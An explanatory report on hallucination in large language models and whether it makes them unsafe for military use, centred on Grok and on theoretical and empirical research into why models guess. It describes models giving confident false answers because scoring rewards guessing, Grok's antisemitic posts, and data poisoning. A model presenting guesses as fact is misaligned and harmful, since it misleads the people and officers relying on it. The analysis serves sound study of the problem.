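# Hallucination in large language models and whether it makes them unsafe for military use

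## What hallucination is and which military uses are in question

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that has learned to predict text and that answers questions one piece of a word at a time. The chatbots ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok all run on LLMs. Their answers are nearly always fluent and often right, but some are false, such as a wrong date of birth or a reference to a court ruling that was never issued. Researchers use the term hallucination for a plausible but false statement that a model presents as fact. An occasional hallucination is often tolerable for a student or a cook, but armed forces now use the same models, and a false statement about a person, a ship or a building may reach someone with the authority to act on it. Whether this makes LLMs unsafe for military use depends on how often they produce errors, who notices the errors, and above all what the models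 are used for.

Grok is a good case to follow because it is a public chatbot with a record of factual errors, and the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which its present leadership calls the Department of War) has adopted it. *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades* (Deutscher, 2026) recounts that Elon Musk founded Grok's maker as xAI and later folded it into his rocket company, SpaceX. xAI then became SpaceXAI. In October 2026, Musk said the name would change again, to SpaceXSI, after President Trump called for a shift to the term "Super Intelligence", according to *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive* (Chu, 2026). *Musk's SpaceXSI Denies Liability in UK Lawmaker's Over Grok Images Suit* (Claims Journal, 2026) gives the company's legal name in a London lawsuit that autumn as SpaceX Super Intelligence LLC. This report calls the company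 xAI, the name most people still know.

SpaceXAI released Grok 4.7, the current full version, on 21 September 2026 (*Introducing Grok 4.7*, 2026). Grok 4.8 was still in beta at the end of November and had no release date, according to *xAI Weekly* (2026), a newsletter from the consultancy Big Hat Group.

### How a model produces an answer

The software first splits the user's question, called the prompt, into tokens, which are short words or fragments of words. The network then computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, usually one of the most likely, adds it to the text, and repeats the process with the longer text until the answer is complete. The choice is normally partly random, so the same question can produce different answers. The software doesn't look up facts unless someone has connected the model to a search engine or a database. Anything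 the model can reproduce about Einstein's birthday is stored in the same numerical weights as its grammar.

Those weights come from training, which has two main stages. During pretraining, an algorithm goes through a very large body of text and adjusts the weights to give higher probabilities to the tokens that actually came next. This produces a base model, which imitates written language well. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that large collections of text contain numerous factual errors and that base models can replicate them. Post-training then tunes the base model to behave as its maker wants. Engineers supply sample answers, people or other models rate the outputs, and in reinforcement learning an algorithm makes highly rewarded outputs more likely. Post-training removes some falsehoods, including common misconceptions and conspiracy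 theories.

For Grok 4.7, xAI trained a new, larger base model, then gave it a longer run of reinforcement learning on harder tasks. SpaceXAI describes the result as better at verifying its own work. On 10 November 2026, Musk said that Grok 4.8 had moved from pretraining into reinforcement learning and that the team had extensively revised its sample answers (EconoTimes, *Musk Says Grok 4.8 Enters Reinforcement Learning Before Limited Rollout*, 2026). Changes to either pretraining or reinforcement learning can alter how often a model errs and on what subjects, so a test of one version of Grok is weak evidence about the next.

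No body of text covers everything, so any model will be asked questions it has no basis for answering. It can then abstain, which means responding "I don't know" or declining to answer instead of guessing. A model that abstained on every question would never hallucinate, but it would be useless. Users want a model to abstain only on the questions it would get wrong, and for that it needs some usable signal of which questions those are.

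Calibration concerns that signal, and is the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right. Kalai and colleagues use the standard comparison with a weather forecaster, who is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain, and likewise for every other percentage. Calibration differs from accuracy, so a model that is right only half the time is perfectly calibrated if its confidence is always 50%. But it is a far better source than an equally accurate model that is always 95% confident, because its users know to check its answers.

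People reading a chatbot's answer don't see the probabilities behind its sentences, which tend to sound equally confident whether those probabilities were high or low. The probabilities may also become less reliable during post-training. Kalai and colleagues note this risk and reprint OpenAI's measurements showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining.

### Errors against the document and errors against the world

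The definition of hallucination excludes gibberish, because it is not plausible, and short stories, because nobody offers them as fact. It also excludes many other kinds of error, such as misspellings. The word is a poor one, since the fault has little in common with a person seeing things that are not there, but it remains in common use.

Researchers commonly classify hallucinations by what they contradict. Some contradict the material in the prompt. Kalai and colleagues asked several models how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and told them to give just the number if they knew it. The word in the prompt shows that the answer is one, but DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, returned 2 or 3 in ten separate trials, and two other chatbots did no better, with answers as high as 7. Models make this mistake partly because they receive the word as tokens, something like D, EEP, SEE and K, instead of letters.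 DeepSeek-R1, a sister model of DeepSeek-V3 that writes out intermediate steps before it answers, spelled the word letter by letter and got the count right.

Other hallucinations contradict facts about the world. The researchers also asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the paper's lead author, again telling it to answer only if it knew. Instead of abstaining, the model guessed 3 July, 15 June and 1 January in three attempts, all of them wrong because Kalai's birthday is in autumn.

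These tests date from May 2025, and a newer model may well pass both. They remain useful because the two errors call for different remedies. Spelling out the steps fixed the letter count. No amount of reasoning will produce a stranger's birthday, which follows from nothing else and has to come from a record somewhere. (It is tempting to blame the habit of writing one token at a time, but Kalai and colleagues reject that explanation and trace the errors to the statistics of fitting a model to language at all.)

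The two kinds of error also need different checks. Suppose an officer asks a model to summarize a port inspector's report. If a ship's departure date is the 14th in the report but the 4th in the summary, anyone can find the error by comparing the two. If the summary adds that the ship belongs to a sanctioned company, and the report contains nothing about ownership, the officer can tell from the report only that the claim came from elsewhere. To learn whether the claim is false, the officer needs another source, which may not be available for an obscure ship.

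### Faults that are easy to confuse with hallucination

Much of the criticism of Grok concerns problems other than hallucination. In July 2025 the chatbot posted antisemitic statements and praise of Adolf Hitler. According to *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior*, xAI blamed a code update that made the model rely too heavily on extremist views from users of X, Musk's social network; the company deleted the posts and apologised. A military customer has every reason to ask what a company's engineers can do to a model's conduct with a single update, but that question would be just as pressing if the model never hallucinated.

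The sexualised images that users made with Grok without the subjects' consent are even further from hallucination. Jess Asato, a British member of parliament, is suing the company over images of her. Claims Journal reported that part of the company's defence is that reasonable viewers would recognise the pictures it left online as fictitious. This is nearly the reverse of the problem with hallucination, where the damage begins when somebody believes the output. Leaked conversations are a failure of confidentiality. A leaked chat can be accurate in every line, which may make the leak worse for an army.

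Data poisoning is closer to hallucination. An adversary plants false text where a model will absorb it in training or find it in a search, and the model then repeats the claim. Stale data has a similar effect without an adversary. A model asked who commands a brigade may name last year's commander because its training text or database stops there. Both answers meet the definition of hallucination because they are plausible, false, and stated as fact, but the model invented neither. Another common definition, which Kalai and colleagues also mention, classifies these cases better because it counts only output with no grounding in the training data or the prompt. The distinction matters because each problem needs a different repair. Updating the database corrects the stale answer and guarding the sources helps against the poisoned one, but a model with clean and current data can still invent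 a person's birthday.

Hallucination also differs from lying. A liar believes one thing and intends to make someone else believe the opposite. Hallucination requires neither the belief nor the intention, and Kalai and colleagues compare it with a student bluffing in an exam. The distinction is not perfectly sharp, because earlier research they cite found signals inside models that help predict whether an answer is accurate. A model can therefore produce a confident sentence while its internal signals indicate that the answer may be wrong. This is a good reason to build detectors, but it is not evidence that the model intends to deceive, which would have to be shown separately.

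### Four levels of military use

Hallucination, already familiar from homework and web searches, became an urgent military concern in January 2026, when Pete Hegseth, the US defense secretary, announced that Grok would join Google's AI inside the Pentagon's network. He promised leading models on "every unclassified and classified network throughout our department" and said that data from intelligence databases would also go into AI systems, according to Michigan Public's *Pentagon is embracing Musk's Grok AI chatbot as it draws global outcry*.

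"Military use" covers very different activities, and an argument that holds for one can fail badly for another. This section divides them into four levels by how much stands between the model's output and the use of force. The examples are illustrative and do not describe real incidents.

Office work is the lowest level, where a model drafts memos, condenses regulations, writes code or answers questions about leave. A false statement might put a non-existent rule into a contract or send a soldier to the wrong form. Most such errors waste time and money but can be corrected later. However, armed forces also do paperwork about ammunition storage, drug doses and aircraft maintenance, and an invented figure in a maintenance summary can lead to a crew's death.

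In intelligence analysis, the model translates intercepted messages, summarises reports, or compiles what is on file about a person or place. Other people then rely on its output in their own work. A false link between a man and an armed group might enter one report and be copied into two later ones, by which time nobody remembers that a machine guessed it. An analyst who finds all three reports may take them for independent confirmation. The error could lead to surveillance or arrest of the wrong person, or give a commander a false picture of where the enemy is. A model can also wrongly report that something is absent, for example by stating in a summary that a site is empty.

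The next level is recommending targets or plans. Software that does this is called a decision-support system, which gives people information or recommendations while a person formally decides. A model might rank buildings for attack and describe a clinic as a barracks, or propose a route across a bridge that cannot carry the vehicles. Acting on either recommendation could kill people. The human reviewer is the safeguard, so safety depends on whether that person has the time, independent information and willingness to disagree. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, matters more at this level than at any other.

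When an LLM controls a weapon, its output directly triggers the action. No person reviews the output first, so if the model falsely identifies an object as a hostile vehicle, the weapon fires before anyone can correct the error. Many weapons with some autonomy, however, use radar rules or image classifiers and contain no LLM. They make their own mistakes, but findings about chatbots don't directly apply to them. Governments have set a limit on the most extreme uses at least once, when the Biden administration's framework of late 2024 prohibited any system that would automate the deployment of nuclear weapons. Michigan Public reported in January 2026 that it was unclear whether the prohibition still stood.

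The levels describe uses rather than products, which makes them hard to enforce. One model on one network can serve a clerk, an analyst and a targeting officer on the same afternoon, and text moves between them. A clerk who asks for a background note on a town is doing office work. If the note wrongly calls a warehouse disused and someone later attaches it to a strike plan, the error has moved up two levels without anyone deciding to use the model for targeting.

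## How training on text produces false statements

Models learn some falsehoods from their training text, but a base model would produce false statements even if every sentence in that text were true. Pretraining teaches a model to imitate text, and a good imitation includes new statements about people, dates and places, many of which the model has no way to get right. Kalai and Vempala formalized this as a theorem in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2024, first circulated in 2023), and a broader version followed in 2025.

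### Why a good predictor makes things up

"Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate" gives the example of a sentence reporting that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. A phone keyboard trained on such sentences can usefully suggest "sandwich" after "tuna". If the same software writes whole lunch reports by itself, nearly all of them will be false, because it has learned the form of a lunch report but has no record of what most people ate.

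What someone ate for lunch is an arbitrary fact, meaning that nothing else in the text determines it. Systematic facts follow from rules, so a model that has learned how numbers work can tell that 572 is less than 120,523 without having seen the two together. Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason for a model to hallucinate about systematic facts. Kalai and colleagues compare arbitrary facts to a collection of pet photographs labelled with each animal's birthday. Software can learn to tell cats from dogs, but no amount of training will let it determine a cat's birthday from a photograph. Publication dates are also arbitrary. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) points out that no rule makes 1977 the year of *The Shining*, so a model has to learn the date through repetition.

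Suppose that the training text contains many true lunch reports, and that half of them describe a lunch no other document mentions. Then about half of all future lunch reports will describe lunches missing from the training text. A calibrated model matches the text it learned from, so it has to give about half of its probability to unseen lunches. False lunches far outnumber true ones, and the model has no way to distinguish them, so nearly all of that half goes to falsehoods. Kalai and Vempala conclude that the model would hallucinate in about half of its lunch reports.

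The proof needs four assumptions about the facts. The first three are that each document contains at most one fact, everything in the training text is true, and far more false statements are possible than true ones. The fourth and most important is that the training text gives no reason to think one unseen statement is more likely to be true than another. This assumption fails if people eat the same lunch every day, since a model could learn their habits and make fewer errors. The proof also assumes that documents are independent samples from a world that doesn't change.

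### The "Is it valid?" test

That first version left out users' questions and the option of abstaining, both of which every chatbot has. Kalai and Vempala added them in the 2025 paper with Ofir Nachum and Edwin Zhang. *Nature* published a revised form of that paper in April 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026).

Their argument starts from an easier task than writing. A program receives a statement and has to classify it as valid or as an error. Half of the test items come from the same source as the training text, which the theorem assumes to be free of errors, and the other half are plausible errors picked at random. Any language model can take this test. If the model gives a statement a probability above a set threshold, that counts as the verdict "valid", and otherwise as "error". The threshold is one divided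 by the number of possible errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that for any model:

err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

- err is the model's error rate when it writes, or the probability that a statement it generates is an error.
- err_iiv is the share of the "Is it valid?" test that the model gets wrong.
- |V| is the number of valid statements, and |E| is the number of plausible errors. For a single birthday, the valid responses are the right date and "I don't know", against 364 wrong dates, so the ratio is about half a percent.
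- δ measures miscalibration. Take all the statements that the model rates above the threshold. δ is the gap between how often the model generates statements from that group and how often they occur in the source of the training text.

The factor of two comes from the two ways a model can fail the test. The first is to accept a false statement, which means the model's probability of writing it is above 1/|E|. Each false statement makes up only half of 1/|E| of the test, so the model writes it at least twice as often as the test contains it. The second is to reject true statements by rating them below the threshold. A calibrated model must generate low-rated statements about as often as real text contains them. At most |V| of these statements are valid, and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so together they account for at most |V|/|E| of the model's output. The rest of its low-rated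 output must be errors.

For the bound to matter, δ must be small, and ordinary pretraining tends to make it small. If the model generated its high-rated statements too often or too rarely, scaling all their probabilities up or down together would improve its predictions of the training text, so training pushes towards closing the gap. (A small δ is no sign of knowledge. A model that gave every statement the same probability would have a δ of zero and be useless.)

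The theorem is useful because researchers already understand why classifiers fail. Spelling follows patterns, so a decent model learns to recognise misspellings. Sometimes the pattern exists but the model is too crude to represent it. The trigram models of the 1980s and 1990s predicted each word from only the previous two. After "completely out of", such a model has no basis for choosing between "her mind" and "his mind", so it errs at least half the time if "she" and "he" sentences are equally common. A better model fixes this error, but no improvement to the model can recover a birthday that was never in the training text.

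### Two hundred birthdays in a thousand

Kalai and colleagues estimate the number of such birthdays from the singleton rate, which is the share of facts of a given kind that appear exactly once in the training text. Suppose the text contains 1,000 statements of somebody's birthday, counting repeats of the same person's birthday, and 200 of them are the only statement of that person's birthday. The singleton rate is then 20%, and a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong if the questions cover famous and obscure people in the same proportions as the text.

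The model may have memorised all 200 of those birthdays. The singletons matter because their number indicates how much is missing from the text, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. If 200 of a birdwatcher's 1,000 sightings were of species seen only once, then roughly one in five of the next sightings will be of a new species. Likewise, about one in five of the next birthday questions will concern someone whose birthday the text never gave, and a model that guesses will be right about once in 365 tries.

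The exact bound, which holds with a probability of at least 99%, is:

err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here sr is the singleton rate, min|E_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers for any question (364 for birthdays), and N is the number of training examples. With 1,000 examples, the third term is about 2.4, which is larger than any possible error rate, so the 20% is an estimate rather than a guarantee. With 100 million examples and the same singleton rate, that term shrinks to 0.015, and a perfectly calibrated model must get at least about 18% wrong. The theorem's converse is that an efficient, calibrated algorithm exists with an error rate of at most about the singleton rate, so no one can prove a much higher floor for calibrated models in general.

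This version assumes that the right answer to each question is random and independent of the others, that there is only one way to write it, that the training text is true, and that users ask the same mix of questions as the text. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors when the text contains falsehoods or the questions differ from it. Hidden patterns in the facts would reduce errors.

The bound varies a great deal by subject. Country capitals appear over and over in training text, so their singleton rate is near zero and the bound implies no meaningful minimum error rate. Models rarely get them wrong. Models are notorious for inventing references to books and articles, which the singleton argument doesn't explain, because authors and publishers repeat real references in many places. Kalai and Vempala suggest that models may lack the capacity to store so many titles, and they see a case for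 looking references up in a database, even one compiled from the same training text. Collecting more text may not lower the bound for subjects with many one-off facts, because in many natural collections the share of items that appear exactly once stays constant as the collection grows. Port logs and patrol reports presumably contain many such facts.

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the theory on very simple models trained on artificial facts, where they could count every error. Hallucination rose roughly linearly with the singleton rate. They then gave extra weight to 312 training examples, about 6% of the total, which made the models overconfident about those facts. This worsened calibration and in some cases halved hallucination. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026), which reuses their set-up,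 cites a later version of the work for a reduction of up to 40%. These models are far simpler than Grok, so the percentages won't carry over. But the experiment supports the theory's main prediction and shows that developers can reduce false statements by accepting worse calibration.

### Errors that the bound leaves out

Some training text is false. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) cites findings that common collections of web text contain 2–3% demonstrably false claims. Pretraining treats satire, rumour and reference works alike, so a model can assign a higher probability to an often-repeated falsehood than to the truth. Where sources disagree, a model may learn both versions and give one or the other depending on how the user words the question.

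A model can also get a fact wrong even when its training text contained it. Rare facts appear only a few times in training, and later training can overwrite them. Mohsin and colleagues report that GPT-4, a 2023 model, was more than 90% accurate about very popular subjects but less than 40% accurate about people whose Wikipedia pages get very few views. Current models will do better, but the theory predicts this gap between famous and obscure subjects.

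A model trained on the sentence "A is B" may fail to learn that B is A. Berglund and colleagues named this the reversal curse, and Kalai and colleagues list it among the known causes of hallucination. For example, a model might correctly name the company that owns a certain ship but invent a ship when asked what the company owns, even though the training text contains the answer.

A model's training data contains nothing about events after the training cutoff. According to Mohsin and colleagues, more than half of what a model has learned in fast-moving fields can go out of date within six months. Models also have trouble telling lasting facts from temporary ones, and may combine answers from different years into one that was never true.

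Some questions could not be answered from any training text. Kalai and Vempala give the example of a prompt asking for the names of the 15 Elves of San Salami, who don't exist. Kalai and colleagues consider a request to decrypt a securely enciphered message, which no practical amount of computing can fulfil without the key. An intelligence officer might well ask a model to decrypt such a message, and the model could only guess or abstain.

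The singleton argument does not cover errors that contradict a document in the prompt, such as a summary that misstates its source. The prompt contains the correct information, and Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for such errors to be unavoidable, since software that can detect them could filter them out. In principle, then, a model that summarizes an inspector's report should be easier to make reliable than one that answers questions about the ship's owner from memory.

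### Is hallucination inevitable?

Several papers claim to prove that hallucination is inevitable. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, define hallucination as any mismatch between a model and a computable "ground truth" function that gives the right answer to every input. They show that LLMs cannot learn all such functions, so a model used as a general problem solver must sometimes fail. Mohsin and colleagues give a proof of this type in a few lines. They list every possible model and every possible input. They then define the correct answer to the first input as something other than the first model's output, the correct answer to the second input as something other than the second model's output, and so on, which makes every model wrong at least once.

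They also claim that every model is wrong infinitely often. The formula in the printed proof mistakenly uses each model only once, but this is easily fixed by going through the list in an order that returns to every model infinitely often. Another of their proofs uses the halting problem. Turing showed in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will ever finish. A model that must answer yes or no to all such questions will therefore make infinitely many errors. If it made only finitely many, someone could add a table of corrections and obtain the program that Turing proved impossible.

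These results are sound once repaired, but they establish less than the word "inevitable" suggests. The halting proof permits only yes or no as an answer. In the list argument, a model that responds "I don't know" counts as hallucinating because the correct answer is always a definite one. The list argument also constructs its "truth" solely to make the models wrong, and nothing shows that facts about ships or birthdays behave that way. Even if a model fails on infinitely many questions, those could all be questions that nobody asks. A 2025 reply makes this point in its title, *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*. Mohsin and colleagues' argument that a finite model cannot store unlimited arbitrary facts is more relevant to practice, but a model can lack a fact without inventing one.

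Kalai and colleagues answer the impossibility claims with a counterexample. A system that answers only from a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else, never hallucinates. By their theorem, this system can't be calibrated as a base model is, and they conclude that hallucination is inevitable only for base models. Kalai and Vempala had already warned that their result did not mean hallucination is inevitable. The counterexample is valid, but the system is very limited. It doesn't show whether a chatbot that answers questions on any subject can avoid hallucination and remain useful.

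Imamura (2026), in *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability*, connects the two positions by asking how many questions a system can answer if it must never be wrong. He considers formal theories rich enough for Gödel's incompleteness theorem to apply. No program that always finishes can answer yes to every provable statement in such a theory and no to every disprovable one, even if it may abstain on all other statements. So a system that never errs must leave some answerable questions unanswered. This is a worst-case result about mathematics, and Imamura notes that it gives no estimate of how often real chatbots err. He adds that in some simpler theories, such as arithmetic with addition alone, a program can in principle answer every question correctly.

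Das and Srivastava (2026) argue in *Innovation* that giving up calibration is not enough by itself to prevent hallucination. They drop calibration but keep two of Kalai and Vempala's assumptions, that true statements are rare and that unseen statements are all equally likely to be true. Hallucination then depends on "innovation", the probability that a model produces statements absent from its training text. If at most a million statements are true and a billion are unseen, their bound implies with 99% confidence that at least 90% of the probability the model gives to new statements falls on false ones. More training text doesn't remove the problem as long as the model still innovates. This would explain why Miao and Kearns's trick works, since extra weight on known facts leaves less probability for new statements. The result doesn't apply to the calculator, because its new answers follow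 from rules and so break the assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. Das and Srivastava add that feedback on whether outputs are true could also reduce hallucination while the model continues to innovate. Their experiment is weak support for claims about truth, because the judges only decided whether computer-generated text could pass as a customer review.

*Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) reaches a related conclusion in a more abstract setting, where an algorithm receives valid strings one after another and must generate new ones. If the algorithm may err at some fixed rate, it can handle collections of languages that it otherwise could not, and a higher permitted rate allows it to handle still more. In all these theories, avoiding errors limits the range of what a system can generate. A navy could have a system that never invents a ship's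 owner if it accepted that the system would often return no owner.

Rewarding a model for abstaining only helps if it abstains on the right questions. Models have internal signals that help predict whether an answer is right, so missing knowledge must leave some trace. *Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) therefore goes too far in arguing that a transformer, the type of network behind today's LLMs, has no internal state corresponding to ignorance. It treats "I don't know" as just another phrase that the model has learned to produce in certain contexts, and claims that outside those contexts the model will hallucinate however strongly its makers reward abstention. The internal signals are imperfect, though, and training does little to make a model act on them if its makers score a wrong guess no worse than an admission of ignorance.

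## Why models guess when they do not know

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argue that this scoring causes confident guessing to persist through post-training. If a model has a 30% chance of naming a ship's owner correctly, a guess earns 0.3 points on average, while abstaining earns zero. Guessing scores better on average than abstaining whenever the guess has any chance of being right, so developers who choose between versions of a model by their test scores will tend to choose one that guesses.

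### Charging for errors

Kalai and colleagues propose penalizing errors and stating the penalty in the question. The instructions might tell the model to answer only if it is more than 75% confident, with one point for a right answer, zero for "I don't know" and a loss of three points for an error. A guess at 30% confidence then earns 0.3 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8 points on average, so abstaining scores better. An answer at 80% confidence earns 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average, so it is worth giving.

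If an error loses L points, an answer with probability p of being right scores p − (1 − p)L on average. This is positive only when p is greater than L/(1 + L), so a penalty of 1 sets the threshold at 50%, a penalty of 3 at 75% and a penalty of 9 at 90%. (The 2025 paper prints a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but its formula gives 3, as does the *Nature* version.) Some exams for people, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT, have also penalized wrong answers.

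Researchers have penalised errors for decades, usually without telling the model. Kalai and colleagues want the penalty stated in the prompt because the right amount of caution depends on the use. An invented expansion of an acronym, for example, does less harm than an invented load limit for an elevator. When the penalty is hidden, a cautious model scores higher under some penalties and a model that guesses more often scores higher under others, so developers can keep arguing about which penalty is fair. Stating the penalty would in principle allow a single model to do best at every level by adjusting how often it abstains.

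In February 2026 Kalai and colleagues tried this on four models, including Grok 4. They used SimpleQA, which has 4,326 short factual questions, such as which years Antonio López de Santa Anna was vice president. They compared each model's ordinary answers with a safeguard in which the model answers twice, then checks whether the two answers agree. If they do, the user gets the first answer; otherwise the model abstains. The table gives the results when the prompt did not mention scoring. The shares of wrong answers are calculated from the published scores and may be off by about a percentage point.

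| Model | Right, ordinary | Wrong, ordinary | Right, with safeguard | Wrong, with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The safeguard removed about two-thirds of Grok 4's wrong answers, but it also cut the share of right answers from 49% to 36%. A leaderboard that counts only right answers would rank the safer version lower. Once the prompt stated the scoring, the safeguard raised every model's score at every penalty tested. (With no penalty, it chose the better of the two answers instead of abstaining.)

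Stating the penalty in the prompt helped even without the safeguard. With one point off for each error, Grok 4 scored 0.02 per question when the prompt didn't mention the penalty and 0.22 when it did. But at penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, which is worse than answering "I don't know" to every question. A negative score at a penalty of 9 means that fewer than 90% of the answers given were right. An officer who adds "answer only if you are 90% sure" to a prompt can expect more abstentions, but can't assume that 90% of the remaining answers will be right.

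The experiment shows that accuracy scores discourage a useful safeguard. It doesn't measure how much of a model's hallucination comes from scoring. A company can still accept a lower accuracy score in exchange for fewer errors.

### Whether the benchmarks have changed

Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks in June 2025 and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The nine included SWE-bench, which tests software repairs, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions. The exception was WildBench, where a language model grades answers to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. A response that doesn't help the user scores 3 or 4 under its instructions, and a fair response with problems such as hallucinations scores 5 or 6, so "I don't know" could score lower than an invented answer.

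Humanity's Last Exam also measures calibration, and in 2025 most models had calibration errors above 70%. Kalai and colleagues caution against treating that figure as a measure of hallucination, because a model that gave only false answers, each with a stated confidence of 0%, would have no calibration error.

Change since the proposal has been limited. The *Nature* version, published in April 2026, still calls for the main benchmarks to change, but it cites one step in that direction, a "net score" in Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 that subtracts a point for each wrong answer. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) deducts four points, which makes an answer worthwhile only above 80% confidence. It applies this penalty to products that answer from retrieved documents, without telling them, in order to measure how they behave as sold. In August 2026, the paper still described conventional leaderboards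 as rewarding guesses.

### What human raters can reward

The human ratings used in post-training can also reward guessing. Raters compare answers to the same question, and a second model learns to predict their preferences and uses those predictions to reward the model being trained. This method works well against falsehoods that raters recognise.

Training a model on human ratings works less well when the rater doesn't know the answer. Suppose one response names a ship's owner and the year of purchase, while another admits that the owner is unknown. A rater with no time to look up the ship can judge only the writing, and the first response looks more helpful. If raters often choose such responses, the model learns to make specific, confident statements whether or not they are true.

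Earlier research cited by *I-CALM* (2026) found that training on human feedback can amplify overconfident language. Consistent with this, OpenAI found that GPT-4's calibration worsened during reinforcement learning. But OpenAI measured the effect of that training as a whole, so its results don't show how much of the change came from raters preferring confident answers. Mohsin and colleagues partly blame right-or-wrong grading for overconfidence in models trained on human feedback.

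### Whether step-by-step reasoning helps

Developers strengthen models' step-by-step reasoning with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. This reasoning helps when a model can work out the answer, such as when counting letters. For facts that a model has to recall, the evidence is mixed but leans towards reasoning increasing hallucination.

*Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) compared models with and without large-scale reinforcement learning, such as DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B with Qwen2.5-32B. The models with this training hallucinated much more on all three benchmarks. A manual check of 200 cases from one benchmark traced most of the errors to incorrect reasoning steps. Several smaller models in the comparison had only learned to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, so their results are weak evidence about reinforcement learning itself.

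The order and combination of training stages may partly explain how often reasoning models hallucinate. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (2025) found more factual errors in models trained with only fine-tuning on worked examples or only reinforcement learning, and better results in models trained with both. It adds that visible reasoning may lead users to trust false answers. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, reports growing evidence that reasoning models hallucinate more, but says the effect of combining both stages is disputed. Another survey, *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), finds the problem mainly in simpler tasks that need little reasoning, such as short factual questions.

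Such comparisons are hard to interpret because two models usually differ in more than their reasoning. *The Reasoning Trap* (2025) isolated the reasoning step, though only for one small model and one kind of error, tool hallucination, in which a model tries to use a tool it does not have, such as a search function. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in two ways, with the same data, rewards and settings. Before this training, the model's rate of tool hallucination when no suitable tool was available was 34.8%. The rate rose to 41.4% when the model learned to call tools directly, and to 90.2% when it had to write out its reasoning first. The reasoning version also earned a higher training reward, 0.45 against 0.28, so developers who watched only the reward would have preferred it.

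Reasoning doesn't always make a model guess more. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* reported that the company's early reasoning models, o1-mini and o1-preview, declined to answer more often than GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o, and suggested that they might use their reasoning to recognise what they don't know. OpenAI's later reasoning models vary widely in how often they decline. When Kalai and colleagues ran SimpleQA without telling the models how answers would be scored, o4-mini abstained on 2.6% of the questions and GPT-5-mini on 63.2%. Since both models reason before they answer, some other part of their training must account for most of that gap.

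### How a familiar name turns off "I don't know"

Better incentives can work only if a model has some internal sign of what it doesn't know. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues looked for one in two small Google models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B, in *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024). They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs, and counted an item as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They then used sparse autoencoders, which separate a network's internal activity into patterns called features. Across all four categories, some features were active almost only for known items and others almost only for unknown ones. For example, a known-item feature responded to "Michael Jordan" and an unknown-item feature responded to the misspelling "Michael Joordan".

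To test whether these features affect behaviour, the researchers altered them while the 2B chat model answered 100 questions about unknown items. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made the model decline nearly every time, and removing it made refusals much rarer. Strengthening the "known" feature reduced refusals only slightly, but in one example it led the model to invent details about Wilson Brown, a non-existent player it had declined to discuss without the change. The effects were weaker in the 9B model and in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

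The autoencoders were trained on the base model, before it learned to behave as a chatbot. Pretraining therefore seems to produce the signal, and post-training connects it to refusal.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that features leading to a "can't answer" response are active by default in Claude 3.5 Haiku. A name the model has learned a lot about, such as Michael Jordan, activates "known entity" features, which suppress the default and allow an answer. The name Michael Batkin doesn't activate them strongly enough, so Claude declines to guess what sport he plays. When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features, Claude consistently replied that Batkin plays chess.

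A half-familiar name can cause the same failure without any intervention, because the switch responds to the name rather than to the particular fact the user is asking for. If the name is familiar enough to suppress "can't answer" but the model never learned the fact, it produces something plausible instead. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude named a famous deep learning paper that Karpathy did not write, but it declined when asked the same about a less famous researcher. By the same logic, a question about the early career of a general who is often in the news could be more likely to get an invented answer than a question about an unknown lieutenant.

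Anthropic warns that its method captures only a fraction of the computation, even for short prompts, and Claude 3.5 Haiku is an old model. But *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026), which tested a family of Polish models and some others, supports the distinction between knowing a name and knowing the facts. A simple probe of the smallest model's internal activity separated famous names from invented ones almost perfectly, scoring about 0.99 out of 1. Yet the models declined to answer only twice in the whole experiment. The signal was much worse at separating obscure real names from invented ones, scoring between 0.65 and 0.82, and the paper warns against using it to detect false claims about familiar names.

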